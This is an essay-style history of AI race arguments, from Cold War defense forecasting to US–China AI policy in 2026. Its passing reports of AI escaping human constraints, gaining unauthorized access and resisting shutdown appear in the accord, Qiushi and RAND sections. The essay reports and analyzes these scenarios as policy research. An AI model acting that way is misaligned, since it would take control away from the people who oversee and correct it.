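| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of capability (*µ*) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
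| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, and reducing enmity between them always makes it safer. A higher *µ* also makes it safer, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

The least obvious result is that information raises the risk. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, it chooses 0.4. The second team could overtake only by dropping its own safety to 0.2. Overtaking would give it a 20 percent chance of a success worth 1, while staying behind gives it a 40 percent chance of a rival's success worth 0.5. The expected values are equal, so it has no reason to overtake. A closer rival would force the leader to choose a lower safety level.

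RAND and the CIA had spent years reading Soviet papers to find out how close the rival was. In the model, knowing a rival's progress does harm on average, but it helps when the gap is large. In the last row of the table, the leader is ahead by at least 1 in 56 percent of races, and in those races it takes every precaution. Wiesner's panel found something like this gap in 1963, when it reported that the Soviet program was no threat.

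The model can also represent predictions of national ruin. Schlesinger's warning that "we are finished" if the Soviet Union wins amounts to setting *e* near 1. People who want a government to hurry have a reason to make such predictions, and a government that believes them will accept more risk.

The numbers should not be taken as forecasts, because real precautions do not slow a team down at a fixed rate, and a careless leader may lose time to accidents. Armstrong and colleagues also left out the possibility that rivals inspect each other's work and agree on limits, though they suggested sharing technology, merging projects and building trust. They noted that the secrecy their result seems to favor would make agreements harder to reach. In the model, competition destroys all caution only when capability hardly matters, so Vinge's conclusion needs that condition. In the third row, two moderately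 hostile teams that know nothing about either team's capability take no risks at all.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013) combines the race to build AI with the danger posed by the machine itself, which the race arguments of the 1960s had treated separately. The paper draws its account of that danger from Good, Omohundro and Yudkowsky, and cites no study of the nuclear arms race. Its method, game theory, has a longer history at RAND, which hired John Nash as a consultant in 1950. Bostrom used the Cold War directly in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he tabulated how long a second country took to match the first in technologies such as the atomic bomb and the intercontinental missile, as a guide to how large a lead the first AI project might have.

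### From a canceled market to a forecasting tournament

Defense and intelligence agencies had meanwhile returned to Sackman's question of whether anyone could trust expert forecasts. DARPA's Policy Analysis Market would have let traders buy and sell contracts on political, economic and military events in the Middle East. If a contract that pays a dollar when an event happens sells for thirty cents, the traders together put the event's chance at about 30 percent.

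On July 28, 2003, two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced the plan as betting on terrorism, and the Pentagon canceled it the next day. Robin Hanson, an economist who had helped design the market, started the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2006, with FHI's sponsorship and Yudkowsky as his main coauthor. In 2008 the two argued there at length about whether an intelligence explosion was likely, which Hanson doubted. His career is a documented link between DARPA's forecasting and the early debate on AI risk, in which he was one of the main skeptics.

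The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, succeeded with a different design in its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) program, which began in 2010. According to IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, officials wanted better ways to collect probabilities from many analysts, combine them mathematically and present the result.

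Five research teams competed in a forecasting contest from 2011 to 2015, which members of one team describe in *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. A typical question, released in September 2011, asked who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. According to *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a government case study, volunteers answered about a hundred such questions a year. Every day each team sent its forecasts to an independent evaluator, who compared them with what happened and with the simple average of a separate group's forecasts.

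The evaluator used the Brier score, which was invented for weather forecasts. In its simplest form, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 70 percent forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

After two years, the forecasts of the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led at the University of Pennsylvania, were about 70 percent better than the benchmark. Its volunteers received a couple of hundred dollars a year in gift cards, and some spent dozens of hours a week forecasting. The team gave more weight to people who had been right before. It also moved the combined forecast closer to certainty, for instance from 70 to 90 percent, because an average is often too cautious when each person has only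 part of the evidence. If events that a crowd rates at 70 percent happen 90 percent of the time, forecasts of 70 percent score 0.13 on average and forecasts of 90 percent score 0.09, where lower is better.

A one-hour online class improved individual accuracy by about 10 percent. Surveys did better than prediction markets when the team applied its algorithms. When IARPA (2017) released the data, it highlighted the finding that the average forecast of the most accurate forecasters beats individual forecasts.

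ACE kept two features of Delphi, anonymity and the statistical combination of separate judgments. The case study credits anonymity with making people more willing to give numbers that others could score. ACE added what Sackman had found missing, a check on whether the answers were right and whether some people were better forecasters than others. Such a check favors questions that events will settle within a year or so. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question about "the most significant intelligence on earth" to get agreement. An organizer who needs to score answers has an even stronger reason to ask about Russian presidents rather than the control of machines in 2050.

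### Forecasting extinction

Ordinary forecasting tournaments suit short-range questions with quick feedback, and nobody could be rewarded for correctly forecasting human extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) acknowledged this problem and proposed reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting the answers of another well-informed group. This gives them a reason to think carefully, but both groups could score well while making the same mistake.

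The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, the Good Judgment Project's name for its best volunteers. They forecast the chance of catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and of extinction. They then exchanged arguments in teams and revised their answers, with bonuses for persuading others. Tetlock and the superforecasters are both documented links between IARPA and the tournament. Open Philanthropy, a private funder, supported the tournament.

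The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20 percent and of extinction at 6 percent, while the median superforecaster put them at 9 and 1 percent. The two groups differed most on AI. AI experts gave a 3 percent chance that it would cause extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38 percent.

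Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. In RAND's 1964 study, answers had converged after people saw little more than a summary. If argument with money at stake does not produce agreement, some of Delphi's convergence probably came from conformity or turnover, as Sackman suspected.

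The sample also affects the figures. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members often work on AI risk, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out. In a separate survey, the institute found that members of the public gave extinction estimates a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. Participants who had thought about the subject were probably less affected by the answer format, but the result is a reason for caution about any figure for a very small risk.

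By September 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Forecasters had badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. On that question and three language and mathematics benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent. RAND's automation panel had made the opposite mistake, expecting machines to master language decades before they did.

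Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a formula that extended the current trend. The institute found no correlation between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk. These results do not settle who was right about extinction, because a person can be wrong about how fast AI will improve and still be right about whether people will control it.

### Surveys of AI researchers

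The surveys that journalists quote most often have a simpler design. In 2016 Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, and four coauthors polled 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Some respondents estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance of happening within 45 years. Others estimated when machines could fully take over every occupation, which sounds like much the same event, but their combined forecast reached 50% only at 122 years. Answers to RAND's question about intelligence tests had been just as sensitive to wording.

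| | RAND's Delphi, 1963 to 1964 | Tournament on existential risk, 2022 | Surveys of AI researchers, from 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people learned of others' answers | A summary, and the dissenters' reasons | Forecasts and full arguments | Nothing |
| Check on accuracy | None planned | Scores for short-run questions, and predictions of other people's answers | None planned |
| Questions on harm from AI itself | None | Catastrophe and extinction | Extremely bad outcomes, including extinction |

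Grace and her coauthors also asked how likely the long-run outcome was to be extremely bad, for example human extinction, and the median answer was 5 percent. Michie's poll had included a similar question in 1973. AI Impacts has republished that poll, so its staff knew of it, but the question was also an obvious one for people in their circle. The surveys resemble RAND's Delphi even less, since researchers answered alone and only once. The institute's newer panel, which Forecasting Research Institute (2025) launched that November with 339 experts and roughly monthly rounds, is closer to Delphi in form.

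One of Grace's coauthors was Allan Dafoe, who led research on AI governance at FHI. Dafoe (2018) began his research agenda, *AI Governance*, by stating that experts expect superhuman capabilities in strategic domains within decades. Licklider had also used a dated forecast to justify a research program in 1960. Dafoe used his to argue for studying how institutions could handle machines with such capabilities.

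### Jason Matheny and the government's AI studies

Jason Matheny's career connects most of these organizations. In 2007 he published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction, and he worked at FHI before joining IARPA in 2009. He was ACE's first program manager and became the agency's director in 2015. In 2019 he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. He later worked at the White House, and in 2022 he became president of RAND, where staff now study AGI.

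Matheny was already worried about extinction when he began working in intelligence, and he brought that concern with him. If defense-funded futurism had shaped the debate on AI risk mainly by passing on its habits, one would expect people to move the other way, from RAND to the institutes that study extinction. His career shows that the two groups were in contact, but it is little evidence of which one changed the other.

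In 2017, two Harvard graduate students, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, wrote *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* on Matheny's behalf, and Harvard's Belfer Center published it. They compared AI with nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology, and asked how it would affect military, informational and economic superiority, as defense forecasters customarily do. They proposed that the government preserve American technological leadership and support peaceful uses, but also that it reduce catastrophic risk, including through research on AI that fails safely. The Belfer Center's *The Public Policy Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* records a discussion there between Matheny, then IARPA's director, and Eric Rosenbach, a former Pentagon chief of staff.

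That January, JASON gave the Pentagon a very different answer. JASON is a group of mostly academic scientists that has advised the Pentagon since 1960, at first under IDA's management. The office of the assistant secretary of defense for research and engineering had asked it what AI research meant for the department. JASON's members treated AGI as a small research area whose fame among "futurists, science fiction writers, and the public" exceeded its achievements. According to Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, they considered fears of an existential threat from AI at best "uninformed" and traced them to dire predictions about AGI.

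JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* recommends that the Defense Department keep its AGI work "modest" and put more into AI that augments people, the approach Licklider had preferred. The members' briefings were all unclassified and came largely from universities, so the report reflected a common academic opinion as well as a military one. Steven Aftergood, who published news of the report for the Federation of American Scientists (2017), told Motherboard that JASON writes reports only when the Pentagon asks and pays.

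The scientists were concerned about the machines the Pentagon might actually buy. They called deep neural networks "almost unknowably intricate" and warned that engineers have little intuition for how they fail. They doubted that existing methods could verify such systems, and called this a potential roadblock to using them, especially in weapons. Parnas and Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility had made this case in the 1980s from outside the department's advisory system.

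But JASON's account of autonomy left out misalignment. It distinguished the freedom to set one's own goals from the ability to follow complicated rules automatically. JASON found that existing weapons had only the second kind of autonomy and were not even a small step toward the first. Samuel had given Wiener much the same answer in 1960, but as Wiener's bottle factory example shows, a machine can be dangerous without choosing its own goals.

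They advised the Pentagon to treat deep learning as promising and AGI as stagnant, a judgment that soon became outdated. Within six years, developers had used deep learning to build general-purpose models that could write programs, pass professional examinations and converse on almost any subject.

The two government-sponsored studies came out within months of each other. The one whose sponsor had a background at FHI named reducing catastrophic risk as a policy goal, while the one whose sponsor was responsible for military research called such fears uninformed. The conclusions depended on who spent the defense money and how the request was worded, as well as on the money itself.

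The older habits of defense analysis were stronger at CSET. In *National Power After AI*, Daniels and Chang (2021) examined how AI might change the ways countries gain power and compete for it. They acknowledged that their work "benefitted directly" from an early summer study on AI at the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal think tank for comparing the long-term strengths of the United States and its rivals. Andrew Marshall, who had come from RAND, ran that office from 1973 to 2015.

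## 2016 to 2026: the race with China in policy, and the dispute over it

By the time Daniels and Chang wrote about AI and national power in 2021, American officials had been worrying about Chinese AI for about four years. Chinese officials had begun worrying about American AI a little earlier. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a board game that originated in China. In 2017 two professors who advised the Chinese government told The New York Times that the match had been a kind of Sputnik moment for Chinese politicians.

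In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan. The planners wanted China to keep up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. They also called for AI to develop safely and remain controllable.

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, dates American fears of losing an AI race to this plan. The defense contractor Booz Allen and a Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*. By then, each country had treated the other's progress as a sign that it was falling behind, as Americans had treated Sputnik.

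Company leaders soon used the fear of falling behind China to seek government money and argue against regulation. According to Transformer, which cites *The New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch." In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying before senators about the misuse of Facebook users' data, warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave Americans behind Chinese competitors.

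### The commission of 2021 and the controls on chips

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The other members included Jason Matheny, executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, a research director from SRI, and the head of In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for the CIA.

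The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wrote in its final report, in March 2021, that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." It recommended more federal money for AI research, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the military and commercial AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. It also recommended that the United States affirm that only people may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same promise from Russia and China. RAND's analysts had worked on the control of nuclear weapons in the 1950s.

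The Pentagon's request for AI money more than doubled, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but this was well short of a fivefold increase. The advice on exports had more effect. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Transformer, citing *Wired*, traces the key work to a few people whose careers overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan.

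Matheny had worked at FHI and Open Philanthropy had funded CSET, so some of the people and money behind the main American policy for staying ahead of China came from the institutions most worried about AI itself. Transformer discloses that its main funder is also Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and its article draws on a paper that its editor wrote with critics of the race argument.

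### Aschenbrenner and the value of a lead

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays that joined the two concerns. In it he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and added dates and quantities to Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. He estimated that computing power and the efficiency of algorithms were each growing about threefold a year, or about tenfold together. Once machines could do AI research, he argued, hundreds of millions of copies might make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less.

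In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on China, he compared superintelligence with the technology that won the Gulf War in 1991. The American-led coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributed the difference to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, and thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive. He suggested that the leading country might find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

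He acknowledged that Chinese laboratories were at best level with second-tier American ones. But he thought China could make good enough chips, build power plants faster than the United States, and steal the best algorithms from poorly guarded American companies. He wrote that Americans should "operate under the assumption" that China would make a dash for AGI once the Communist Party recognized what was at stake, though he did not claim that the dash had begun.

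Aschenbrenner called controlling systems much smarter than people an unsolved technical problem, and said that failing to solve it could be catastrophic. He argued that a country two years ahead could stop for six months at a critical moment to check its systems, while a country two months ahead would have no margin. He dismissed a safety treaty as "fanciful" because each side would fear that the other was about to break out of it. He wanted the United States to guard its laboratories against spies, build computing and power on a huge scale, and later use its lead to impose safety rules on everyone else. In *The Project* he predicted that the leading laboratories would merge, more or less voluntarily, and that Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars. Cade in 1966 and Good in 1998 had expected competition between countries to end in machines taking control, and Aschenbrenner proposed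 to win the competition before that happened.

The 2013 Oxford model of an AI race supports part of his reasoning, because a longer lead in the model lets the leader be more cautious. How much more cautious depends on the follower's enmity. A lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4 against a moderately hostile follower, but only 0.2 if the follower thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

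Aschenbrenner wrote that the winner of the race would be able to obliterate the loser's armed forces. A Chinese official who believed him would accept more risk to avoid losing, so his argument for an American lead would reduce the safety he expected that lead to provide.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

On November 19, 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) sent Congress its annual report, *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human abilities in every cognitive domain and surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. All twelve voted for the report.

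They proposed two specific actions, neither of which concerned safety. Congress would let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and would fund them. The secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges companies to fill those orders ahead of all others.

The commissioners found that China was advancing rapidly in AI and developing it for military use, but was having "mixed success," and that the United States led in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power. Their findings on AI do not describe a Chinese AGI program. A supporter could answer that the United States could lose its lead, and that it is better to act before a rival has started. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of economic relations with China, which explains its attention to a rival better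 than any habit its members might have inherited from RAND.

The original Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent because it continued after the reason for racing had gone. American leaders started it because they feared a German bomb, but late in 1944 their own intelligence mission found that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left at that point, but almost all his colleagues stayed.

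Three days before the commission's report came out, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The same race and the opposite policy

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and its performance surprised many Americans. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the release showed that the president was right to drop an order that had "hamstrung" American companies.

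In July 2025 the White House published an action plan called *Winning the Race*. It recommended removing regulations, speeding up the construction of data centers, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government, especially for the Defense Department. It also recommended that DARPA lead research on interpreting and controlling AI systems.

These officials had a different idea of what winning meant. Several of them doubted that AGI was near, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea that it was imminent a harmful distraction. Sacks thought the United States would win if the rest of the world ran on American technology. The race had been a reason to keep advanced chips from China under Biden, but it became a reason to sell them under Trump. The government later allowed Nvidia to export its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

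Because the race argument supports opposite policies, it gives officials little help in choosing between them. It is more useful for opposing anything that slows companies down. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that when policymakers equate AI leadership with national security, ordinary policy choices become questions of national survival. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI." The bill would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his veto message objected mainly that the bill judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. The race argument was part of the campaign against the bill, but it is hard to show that it decided the outcome.

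### The accord, the task force and the Anthropic case

On September 29, 2026, the heads of six companies met Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to independent audits and to protections against AI systems gaining unauthorized access, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also lists internal controls and oversight by company boards. All of these commitments are voluntary. Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centers, planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, and told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

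The accord covers machines that gain access nobody meant them to have. This is a problem of control, a danger the 2024 commissioners had left out of their main proposal. Trump still treated it as a domestic matter. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he turned down calls to work on it with China that same week. On November 19, Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* quoted him telling foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation."

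In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Although Clayton's agencies mostly study foreign threats, the task force's first deadlines concern American laboratories rather than Chinese ones. The Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the six companies must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

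The Pentagon had meanwhile designated one of the six, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk, a label officials normally reserve for suppliers that a hostile power might use for spying or sabotage. According to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, in The Next Web, the dispute began when Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full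 court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

The government's worry is reasonable from a commander's point of view, because an army that depends on a supplier's software does not want the supplier to change how the software behaves during a war. But people who fear losing control of AI want somebody to be able to correct a model that goes wrong, and its developer usually knows best how to do so. The judges had to decide whether the developer's influence threatened the customer. They had no occasion to ask who would correct a model once its developer could not. Anthropic's conditions also concerned misuse rather than loss of control.

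### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, is the best-known critic of the race argument. Like Matheny, he used to work at FHI. He has called the race a fiction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as saying, "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win." In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that China's leaders wanted AI mainly to raise productivity and move the economy away from low-cost exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke thought American companies were racing one another and using China to justify it.

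Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) is the fullest recent case for the other side. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so the tighter chip controls it recommends would also help its business. The two sides draw on different kinds of evidence.

| | Signs that China is not dashing for AGI | Signs that China is competing hard |
|---|---|---|
| State plans | The AI+ Initiative, the main national strategy, does not mention AGI, and the five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will explore paths to it (Transformer) | The AI+ Initiative gives high priority to spreading advanced AI through the economy and the state (Anthropic) |
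| Money and chips | The state has not pooled computing power, and Zhipu AI raised about $2 billion while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI (Transformer) | Beijing has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and semiconductors (Anthropic) |
| Laboratories | Leading scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI (Transformer) | The best Chinese models are only about several months behind American ones (Anthropic) |
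| Armed forces | Economic planners compare AI with steam power and electricity, not with nuclear weapons (Transformer) | The military is buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles (Anthropic) |

Most of these statements are compatible. China can compete hard in AI without a state program to reach AGI first, and Anthropic itself warns that the word "race" falsely suggests a finish line. The evidence in the right-hand column justifies concern about Chinese military power and surveillance. It does not show that an American crash program for AGI would be a response to a Chinese one, although the commissioners of 2024 implied this.

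Word counts give some support to the critics. Transformer found that OpenAI's comments on the 2025 action plan mention China more than 30 times and cite it in every proposal, including one to relax copyright rules for training data. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) shows why larger counts are hard to interpret. It used language models to sort 883 AI policy texts by theme. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 differed mainly over whether a text was about safety and security or about national security. A rule against hackers stealing a model could fall under either theme, so a count of texts meant to show that rivalry has crowded out safety depends on an unsettled boundary.

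Translation adds another difficulty. The Chinese term for AGI means something closer to "general-purpose AI," so a Chinese official who uses it may mean ordinary business software. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares security language in American, European and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025, using a dictionary of more than 200 Chinese policy terms to avoid splitting such phrases. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) instead uses human judgment to code 44 government and company documents from the two countries for the risks they name, and finds shared concerns such as the reliability of AI systems.

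Critics also argue that talk of a race can start one. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that his essay helps create the dangerous world it claims to describe. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when the 2025 action plan came out. A Chinese participant told the group that its opening line, about a race for "global dominance," made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is only one remark, but the effect it describes is plausible.

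The criticism that talk of a race helps produce one is hard to reconcile with the criticism that evidence of a Chinese dash is thin. Americans have talked about an AI race since 2017, so if the talk produced a race quickly, the evidence should be stronger by now. Critics can reply that a government may take years to respond, or that China's response has so far gone into making chips at home. Either could be true, but the first reply makes the prediction difficult to test.

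### Whether a lead buys safety

Anthropic argues that companies in a close race will release models without enough testing, and that governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It wants the United States and its allies to build a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it thinks would also improve the prospects for safety talks with China. It adds that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8 percent for American models. The jailbreak test measures protection against misuse, not misalignment.

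In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) accept that a lead could in principle be used to improve safety but doubt that anyone would use it that way. They point out that Aschenbrenner assumed China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home, and that Washington would have to care about alignment once it was ahead. They found little sign of that concern in the Trump administration. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) had earlier denied that a race to AGI was under way.

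Competition among American companies, which Ó hÉigeartaigh points out, makes the difficulty worse. Suppose the United States is two years ahead of China, but its two best laboratories are a month apart. Neither can pause for six months without losing to the other, so neither can use the national lead to pause. Aschenbrenner's plan avoids this problem by merging the laboratories. Anthropic's plan needs the government to regulate them all at the same time, which Anthropic expects to be easier when China is far behind.

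September 2026 provided a partial test of the argument that a lead gives a country room to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development while American models were still ahead. Trump played down the calls and declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The United States did not use its lead to slow down. Defenders of the argument can answer that a lead of several months is the close contest they warned about, and that a longer one might have changed the outcome. *Is AI really getting out of control?* (Krasodomski, 2026), written for the British think tank Chatham House, urges readers to take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not to treat it as cover for protecting American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

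Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* avoids much of the dispute by accepting that the race matters but calculating that safety rules would affect it too little to be worth worrying about. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with stricter export controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. As a rough check, if safety testing took 2 percent of the American computing power, the ratio would fall to about 10.8. Rules that delayed each release by many months would reduce the American lead more, and some people who fear losing control of AI want delays that long.

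### A warning in the party's journal

Chinese officials have also had reason to distrust warnings from abroad. According to Thorbecke's Bloomberg column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), Beijing dismissed some of the American alarm of September 2026 as "fearmongering" meant to hold China back. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, had also treated safety as part of the competition between nations, writing that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

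Chinese policymakers were nevertheless preparing for some of the same dangers, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that month. Thorbecke notes that China's latest AI safety framework warns AI may begin to accelerate its own development.

On November 16 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further, warning in an essay on global AI governance that in an "intelligence explosion," AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The essay also reported that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum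 LessWrong.

The essay made misalignment more central to an official discussion than the American commissions of 2021 and 2024 had in their main recommendations. But it may be the journal's view and not a change in policy, and some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The essay did not call for slowing down, and Chinese companies are not slowing down. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training."

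Trump met Xi in Shenzhen three days after the essay appeared. The next day Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, and Bessent said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's short published record of the meeting adds little detail.

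## 2025 and 2026: what security think tanks ask about advanced AI

Trump and Xi did not specify what their guardrails should prevent. American security think tanks had been working on that question for some time, and RAND, now under Jason Matheny, did much of the work. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd write that RAND launched an initiative in December 2023 to address "one key question": how the US government should respond if AGI emerges. That question covers only how officials should react and leaves the decision to build AGI with the companies.

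According to the funding notice in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), RAND started the initiative itself, not on a military sponsor's orders, and paid for it from operating income and gifts. Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were among those who made or recommended the gifts. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy had also supported research on extinction risk outside government. If donors' worries decided what analysts ask, RAND's papers on AGI should mostly be about machines with the wrong goals.

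### Five hard problems

In February 2025 Jim Mitre, who heads RAND's division for global and emerging risks, and Joel Predd published a paper on AGI and national security. The next month Mitre summarized it for a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre 2025). He asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of people. He then described the five problems in about 500 words.

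| Problem | What might happen | Words, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | One country suddenly gains a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to strike back | 75 |
| Systemic shifts | AGI changes the balance of power as armies adopt it | 110 |
| Empowered nonexperts | A "malicious mentor" teaches untrained people to make dangerous weapons | 90 |
| Artificial entities | An AGI acts on its own, against its makers' intentions, and may resist being turned off | 115 |
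| Instability | Governments racing for AGI misjudge one another and start a conflict | 110 |

Three of the five problems concern rivalry between countries and one concerns misuse. The remaining one covers both misalignment and loss of control and is slightly longer than the others. None of the 25 items from RAND's 1964 automation panel covered either subject. Mitre cited the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on the danger that a machine might resist shutdown, which Bengio had described to another Senate subcommittee in 2023.

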